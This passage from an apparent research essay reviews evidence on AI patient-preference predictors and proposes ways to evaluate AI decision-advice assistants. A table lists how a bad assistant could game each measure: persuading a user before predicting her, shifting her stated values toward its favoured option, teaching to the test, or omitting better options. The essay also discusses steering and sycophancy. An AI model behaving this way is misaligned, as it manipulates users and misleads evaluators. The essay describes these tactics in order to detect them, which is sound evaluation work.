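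In a fourth use, a predictor could draft an advance directive for the patient to correct while they are still able to decide. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a reply to their critics, Earp and colleagues credit Ballantyne and Style with this suggestion. A project at NUS Medicine in Singapore is building a version that learns people's priorities by asking them about different scenarios. Drafting directives seems the safest of the four uses because the patient can still point out mistakes, but it can't help patients who have already lost capacity.

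Even with an accurate probability, the decision depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose the predictor gives a 75% chance that Ana's father would refuse resuscitation, and that letting him die against his wishes would be four times as bad as reviving him against them. Under the threshold rule that Laidlaw and Russell analysed, the doctors should withhold resuscitation only if the probability of refusal is above 80%, so they should try to revive him. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50% and they should not try. The predictor doesn't supply the ratio of four, so somebody has to choose it, and her father may have had his own view of it.

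### What the tests show

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) reports the first machine-learning test on real people. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) and *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) each report an experiment with GPT-4 that used choices by simulated patients. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) tests language models built to imitate particular people, though it isn't about medicine.

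| Test | Sample | Task | Accuracy | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starke and colleagues | 1,811 Swiss survey participants | Would they want resuscitation? | Up to 70.6% | Participants' partners, who did worse |
| Cheng and colleagues (2025) | 50 simulated cancer patients | Which of two treatments? | About 70% | No relatives took part |
| Cheng and colleagues (2026) | 605 simulated transplant patients | Which of two kidneys? | 75.5% from one earlier choice, 80.0% from five | No relatives took part |
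| *Item-Mean Surrogates* | Participants in a large survey | How would they answer other questions? | 89.0% of the accuracy with which people repeat their own answers | 92.6% for predicting the average answer for everyone |

Starke and colleagues trained three models: one on demographic data, one on information that a hospital would probably have on file, and one that added richer information about individual preferences. All three were more accurate than the partners, which is the best evidence so far that a predictor could improve on relatives. But their advantage over always guessing that the person wants resuscitation looks small. In Meier and colleagues' sample, from the Swiss part of the same survey, 63.3% wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar among Starke and colleagues' participants, that guess would have been right about 63% of the time, roughly 7 points below the best model.

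The simulated patients provide weaker evidence. In the kidney study, the researchers generated choices from a statistical model fitted to real patients' answers. GPT-4 therefore had to recover a pattern that followed the statistical model's assumptions, which real people may not follow. The improvement from 75.5% to 80.0% does suggest that a few earlier choices help predict the next one. The 2025 experiment compares its 70% with 50% for caregivers, but that 50% is far below the 68% in the 2006 review.

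*Item-Mean Surrogates* shows that a personalised model can score well without capturing much about the person. The language models predicted people's answers almost as well as people repeated their own, but a prediction that ignored individual differences did better. In another study, the same models had been poor at distinguishing between participants. These results weaken an argument that Earp and colleagues base on non-medical research, in which a model given interviews predicted people's answers with about 85% accuracy. That figure means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of predicting the average answer.

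None of these four tests gave a language model a real patient's own writing and asked it about treatment. Earp and colleagues say they haven't yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

### Objections and replies

Some critics would reject a population predictor even if it were highly accurate. If doctors let Ana's father die because most men like him would refuse treatment, his own reasons play no part in the decision. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes this as a threat to his autonomy. Earp and colleagues answered with the personalised predictor, which would use what he had written. Starke and his co-author Jox, who later helped to build the Swiss predictor, objected that a model still couldn't understand the reasoning behind a patient's preferences, which in their view takes experience of the person and his story.

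Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on what "understand" means, and that people don't form all their preferences by reasoning. They could add that Ana's guess isn't her father's choice either, so if a prediction can't respect his autonomy because he didn't make it, neither can a relative's substituted judgement. Ana and a computer still differ in standing, because her father might accept his daughter's mistake more readily than a computer's.

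He may also never have formed a preference about resuscitation, in which case neither Ana nor a model could find one. A probability near 50% could mean that the model has too little information about him, or that he would have been torn.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* presents the dilemma in its title. If Ana's father once wrote a clear email about life support, she can simply read it. If he never wrote about anything relevant, a model trained on his emails may have little relevant evidence to use. The dilemma seems to overlook a third possibility, that useful evidence may be scattered across 20 years of messages, too many for a relative to read in a night. A model that retrieved the relevant passages would then help Ana, and she could judge them for herself.

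Text a patient wrote years ago may also reflect views the patient no longer holds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* points out that a model may predict what someone thought about a future illness but not what they would think once they had it. The paper replies that human predictions have the same weakness. That is true, but Ana has seen her father since he wrote most of his archive. Developers could give recent text more weight, but this would not account for a change that happened after he stopped writing. Such a change would also raise the same problem as Alice's instructions about unhealthy food, which is whether earlier wishes should still bind a person who has changed.

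Families may defer too readily to an AI's prediction of what a patient would want, especially when they are frightened and short of time. They would then lose the benefit of a second, independent opinion. Suppose Ana judges the patient's wishes correctly 68% of the time and a predictor does so 70% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand. When Ana and the predictor agree, they are right about 83% of the time. If Ana sees the prediction first and adopts it, they always agree but are right only 70% of the time. She should therefore record her own view before she sees the prediction. In practice, the gain would be smaller than 13 points, because both may rely on what most people want and be wrong about the same unusual patients.

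Relatives don't expect to defer to a preference predictor. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was that they should control how it was used. The other five wouldn't use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. However, interviews are weak evidence of how people would act in an intensive care unit.

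There is less data on some groups than others. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* found that most research on changing wishes covers white older adults in North America and Europe. A model's overall accuracy can hide poor predictions for smaller groups. If a model is right about 73% of the people in a group that makes up nine tenths of the sample, and 43% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is still 70%, even though it does worse than a coin toss for the smaller group.

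More data won't fix this if the records reflect unequal treatment. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, because of historical mistrust and cultural differences. A model could learn this pattern without learning which cause explains a particular patient's record. Some of the relatives interviewed feared that predictors would be biased against minorities and that hospitals would use them to deny expensive care. Defenders of predictors can reply that relatives also do worse in some groups. In a study of African-American dialysis patients cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative*, only 35% of pairs agreed about the goals of care. A fair test would therefore compare predictors with relatives within each group.

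Irrelevant features of a prompt, such as its politeness, can change a language model's answers. Earp and colleagues accept this and point out that framing affects people too. A hospital could at least describe the same case to the model in several ways and discard the prediction if it varied.

Defenders also point to the burden on families. HealthDay reported that Wendler and Rid reviewed 40 studies of 2,854 people who had made decisions for patients, and found that the emotional effects often lasted months and sometimes years. A prediction might reassure Ana that she chose as her father would have. But if she overruled it, she might spend years wondering whether she had been wrong.

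### Which disputes evidence could settle

Nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether a prediction of his wishes is right, and if he recovers, the illness may have changed what he wants. Earp and colleagues propose testing predictors on people who can still answer, as researchers have done with relatives' predictions. Where possible, they would also study patients close to losing capacity, comparing predictions from earlier data with what the patients say shortly before they lose it and after any recovery. This second kind of study would show how much accuracy a predictor loses as its data age.

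Such tests could show whether predictors beat relatives, whether personal text improves predictions based on population data, and how results differ between groups. Every test should include a baseline that predicts the most common answer. Researchers could also measure how much relatives defer to a predictor by giving them some deliberately wrong predictions about hypothetical cases and counting how many abandon a correct answer. A trial could compare families' distress with and without a predictor.

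Patients may reasonably differ about whether it matters more to get the treatment they would have chosen or to have their family decide, and more data wouldn't settle the question. While Ana's father could still answer, a doctor could have asked him which mattered more to him and whether he wanted Ana to be able to overrule a prediction.

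## Testing whether the help worked

Researchers can test predictions about patients like Ana's father on people who can still say what they want. The career advice Ana received is harder to test because nobody can look up what she should have wanted. Suppose she retrains and is happy a year later. No single score can distinguish between the possible explanations. The assistant may have helped her find the option that suited her, or it may have talked her into becoming someone who likes retraining. She might also have been just as happy if she had stayed.

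Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades without settling it. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 systematic reviews and found no consensus on how to define or measure an informed choice. One of those reviews counted 178 measures in 86 trials. *Decision quality instrument for treatment of hip and knee osteoarthritis* says there is no gold standard for measuring patients' knowledge, their goals or how well a treatment fits those goals. The study therefore tested its measure of fit against other measures, such as patients' confidence and regret. This check is reasonable, but it can't detect a fault that all the measures share.

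### Six measures and their loopholes

| Measure | In Ana's case | How a bad assistant could score well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting held-out choices | It predicts her answers to comparisons it hasn't seen her make | It persuades her first, then predicts the view it gave her |
| Fit between values and choice | Her option is the best one under the weights she states | It shifts her weights until they fit the option it favours |
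| Understanding | She answers factual questions about all three options | It teaches her what the test covers and leaves out the rest |
| Later regret | She says whether she would make the same choice again | It never tells her about a better option |
| Endorsement after a delay | She approves of how the assistant influenced her | It changes her so thoroughly that she approves |
| Freedom to conclude otherwise | People with other values reach other decisions | It gives erratic advice, so similar people choose differently |

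Approval ratings are missing from the table because people often approve of conversations that mislead them.

To test its predictions, the assistant could set aside some comparison questions, predict Ana's answers, and ask her the questions before giving any advice. As with predictions about patients, an evaluator should compare the assistant's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer, and with Ana's consistency. Suppose she changes 20% of her answers when asked again, and only because of independent slips. She then slips about 11% of the time, since 2 × 0.113 × 0.887 ≈ 0.20. An assistant that knew her preferences perfectly would predict about 89% of her answers correctly, so a score of 85% would be close to the maximum.

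How well Ana's choice fits her values depends on when the evaluator asks about them. Suppose she is family-centred in January, the assistant's praise of the retraining course makes her interest-centred by June, and she enrols. Retraining is the best option under her June weights, but staying is better under her January ones. An evaluator who used only the June weights would record a perfect fit, while one who used only the January weights would count every real change of mind as a failure. The evaluator should calculate the fit under both sets of weights. If the choice fits only her later values, the evaluator should then find out what changed them.

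Regret and endorsement have a similar weakness over a longer period. Each option may change Ana into someone who prefers it, so low regret can't show that she chose well. High regret is more useful because it may reveal that the assistant forecast something badly, such as when she would get home.

Designing for low regret can also influence the choice itself. *Anticipated regret in shared decision-making* reports an experiment in which people chose between lumpectomy and mastectomy. Of those who used a standard decision aid, 77% preferred lumpectomy, the less regret-inducing option, compared with 91% of those whose aid included information about regret. The added information may have helped people, but a developer couldn't tell whether it had by comparing only how much regret people felt with each version.

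A test of understanding has right answers, but someone has to choose the questions. Sprosen and colleagues cite a surgical trial in which 88% of patients wanted to know how an operation would affect their activities in the short term, and 62% wanted the technical details. If the assistant wrote its own test, Ana could get full marks without hearing the course's dropout rate. Someone else should write the test and cover each option equally, and Ana should be able to add questions that matter to her.

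Whether people are free to conclude otherwise is easiest to judge across many users. Suppose 300 people use the assistant, 100 with each of Ana's three possible sets of weights. If they all retrain, the assistant is probably steering them. If 100 choose each option, the assistant may have served everyone well, or it may have recommended options at random, leaving only about 100 people with their best option. An evaluator should check that people's choices vary with their values and stay the same when the assistant lists the options in a different order.

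Reading the conversations isn't a reliable substitute for asking people. *Patients' and Observers' Perceptions of Involvement Differ* found no relationship between patients' reports of how much doctors involved them in decisions about immunotherapy and observers' ratings of that involvement. The sample came from a single centre, but the result is a reason to distrust any grader, human or AI, that judges from a transcript whether Ana made up her own mind.

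### What trials of decision aids found

The best evidence that structured help improves decisions comes from medicine. Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos and websites that set out a decision, describe the benefits and harms of each option, and help people work out what matters to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), a review for the medical research organisation Cochrane, combined 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. The trials covered 71 decisions and compared the aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

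| Outcome | Effect of decision aids | Trials | Certainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 | High |
| Accurate view of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | 25 | High |
| Choice that fits informed values | 1.75 times as many people | 21 | Moderate |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many people | 21 | High |
| Regret | No detectable difference | 22 | High |

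The evidence on knowledge is strong, but only about one trial in ten contributed to the result on values. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a plain-language summary of the review, gives this as the reason for only moderate confidence in the values result. The estimate for values has also changed. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* quotes an earlier Cochrane figure of about 1.3, from eight studies of aids that included an explicit exercise on values.

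Better knowledge could account for much of a decision aid's apparent effect on whether people's choices fit their values. As an invented example, suppose 80% of people in usual care choose in line with their values, and half know enough to count as informed. If the two are independent, 40% make an informed choice that fits their values. A decision aid that raised the informed share to 85% and the fit to 82% would bring the combined figure to about 70%, or 1.74 times as many people, even though fit improved by only 2 percentage points. Evaluators should therefore report knowledge and fit separately as well as together.

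There may also be little room for improvement. *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* found only one study that had measured whether women's choices fitted their values. In that study, 94.2% of women with the aid made choices that fitted their values, compared with 92.7% in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be chance.

*Effectiveness of an Intervention Supporting Shared Decision Making* tested decision aids and clinician training for seriously ill patients who were considering an implanted heart pump. The intervention improved patients' knowledge and the fit between their values and choices, but made no detectable difference to regret. Measuring only regret would have missed both improvements. Decision aids may not prevent regret, or regret may be a poor measure of decision quality because people come to terms with most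 outcomes.

### Exercises that clarify values

Some decision aids for patients only describe the options, while others include an exercise, such as rating or ranking their concerns or listing pros and cons. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, reviewed trials of 43 such methods. In the 11 trials with usable figures, the exercises reduced the share of people whose choice conflicted with their stated values by 4 percentage points. They also slightly reduced *decisional conflict*, a score for how uncertain, uninformed or unsupported people feel about a decision.

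Multicriteria decision analysis, which works much like Ana's table, did best at producing choices that fitted people's values. But Witteman and colleagues warn that it may have succeeded partly because the exercise resembles the test. If Ana typed in careless ratings and did whatever the calculation recommended, her choice would fit her stated values perfectly. A fairer test would ask about her values in a different form, before the exercise and without showing her a total.

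Open conversation, which is closest to what a language-model assistant offers, did not do especially well in these trials. In one trial of patients with advanced cancer, communication improved but distress also increased. Witteman and colleagues still see a drawback in fixed lists of concerns, since patients may be unable to add their own. They also caution that studies of hypothetical decisions heavily influenced their main results.

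An exercise can help people make choices that fit their values without making them feel clearer about those values. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, asked 282 people who had had cancers other than lung cancer to imagine choosing between surgery and radiotherapy for early lung cancer. One group compared 12 pairs of treatment descriptions, with each pair depending on earlier answers. Another group ranked six features of the treatments, and a third did no exercise. The exercises had no overall effect on how clear people felt about their values, but the group that compared descriptions made choices that fitted their values more often than the group with no exercise.

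That second result is tentative. The researchers devised their measure of fit after collecting the data. They also inferred people's values from the comparisons in one group and from a ranking in the others, and this difference could have produced some of the gap. An evaluation of Ana's assistant should still record how clear users feel separately from how well their choices fit their values, because a confident user may have chosen badly by her own standards.

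### What happened after people took AI advice

Transcripts can't show whether advice helped. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic says it couldn't tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind or what people did afterwards, and suggests follow-up interviews. About 22% of people mentioned having sought other support, so even if the outcome were known, a friend might have influenced it more than the assistant did.

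The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, did follow people up in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). It recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults, had each choose health, careers or relationships as a topic, then randomly assigned them to one of nine groups. In eight groups, people spent 20 minutes discussing a personal problem with GPT-4o. These groups differed in whether the model had safety instructions, whether it recommended specific actions, and whether it could see the person's details and survey answers. The ninth group chatted with the model about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

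By then, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. Giving the model personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. AI graders scored the stakes of each piece of advice by how consequential, reversible and time-consuming it was. More than 60% of people followed advice with high or very high stakes, and the researchers found no reliable difference between how often people followed low-stakes and high-stakes advice. However, they hadn't assigned the stakes at random, and their estimate pointed slightly towards people following advice less often when the stakes were higher.

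The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over the hobby chat. Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't. However, the same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies. This may be because people who are ready to change something are more likely both to act and to feel better.

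These results show that people say they act on an assistant's advice, but not whether the advice was good, because nobody measured whether it fitted the participants' values. Three weeks is also too short to judge a career change, and a chat about hobbies differs from the help Ana would otherwise get from a friend or a careers adviser. The researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so current assistants could do better or worse.

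Other recent experiments have tested people's reactions to advice more than its results. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared language models' advice on well-being with top-voted Reddit replies and ranked the models' advice higher overall. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. The experts were judging text, and advice that reads well can still suit the person badly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted moral advice less often when the AI justified it poorly. This is some evidence that people don't follow AI advice blindly, but this tendency protects them less against bad advice that is well argued.

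### Matching one decision-maker

Another way to test a system is to see whether it can choose as a particular person would. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 test questions about insurance plans and three invented customers. Chad was highly tolerant of risk, Alex was highly averse to it, and Brie was in between. An older type of AI system looked up similar past cases and chose the plan that best matched the customer's tolerance for risk. GPT-4 and GPT-5 instead received a description of the customer. For each question, the researchers asked the model to answer five times as that customer and five times as one of the other two, then combined the answers.

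The approaches matched the customers about equally well, though the older system did slightly better for Brie. But no customer had chosen any of the plans. The researchers set the right answers by using a small neural network to estimate the risk tolerance that went with each plan. The test therefore shows whether a system can apply a known attitude to risk, but gives little evidence of whether it can discover a real person's attitude. Ana also weighs several concerns at once and may change her mind. A test closer to her situation would have real people choose among insurance plans or jobs, then check how well each system predicts choices it hasn't seen.

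### An evaluation plan for Ana's assistant

One person's result can't show what would have happened without the assistant, so the evaluation needs many people with decisions like Ana's. Reder and Kolip (2017), in *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?*, offer a model for the timing. They randomly assigned a sample of 7,400 women to a standard brochure or a decision aid, and collected answers before the material, after it and three months later. A career takes longer to judge, and Witteman and colleagues describe a trial in which an exercise reduced regret only after a year, so the last interview should come after at least a year.

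| When | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| Before the advice | Which way she leans; her weights, with the range for each concern; answers to held-out comparisons, some of them asked twice; what she knows; which changes in herself she would welcome |
| Immediately after | Her understanding of every option; her weights again; how conflicted she feels; her choice and reasons; what would have changed her mind |
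| A year later | What she did; whether the forecasts of pay and hours were right; her weights and any regret; whether she endorses the way she reached the decision |

The evaluator should hide Ana's first set of answers from the assistant, so that it can't tailor its advice to them or learn the held-out comparisons. At the last interview, Ana should answer the questions about her weights and regret before she sees her old record. She can then read it and say whether she approves of how she changed.

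Researchers should randomly assign people to use the assistant, a fixed information sheet with the same facts and a simple calculator for weights, or whatever help they would normally seek. Comparing the assistant with normal help shows whether it is useful at all, and comparing it with the sheet shows what the conversation adds. Within the assistant group, the researchers should also vary the order of the options. Answering questions about values may itself change a decision, so the researchers could also have a randomly chosen group skip the first interview to see whether its members choose differently.

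Such a trial has to be large. Suppose 20% of people with the sheet make a choice that conflicts with their earlier values, and the assistant reduces this to 16%, the size of improvement Witteman and colleagues found for values exercises. The trial would need roughly 1,450 people in each of the two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more people to allow for dropouts, who may include many of those whose decisions went badly.

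The researchers should decide in advance what would count as failure. If the assistant's users understand their options no better than people given the same facts on a sheet, and their choices fit their earlier values no better, the conversation has added nothing to justify its extra influence. It would be worse if the users' weights shifted towards one option while the other group's didn't, and the users' choices depended on which option the assistant listed first. That pattern would be strong evidence of steering, and the assistant should then fail the test even if its users report high satisfaction and low regret a year later.

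Ana can still run a smaller check on her own case. After a year, she can compare the assistant's forecasts with what happened and look for facts it had but didn't mention. If it had information that her employer offered part-time work but left that out, its help failed, even if she is happy on the course.
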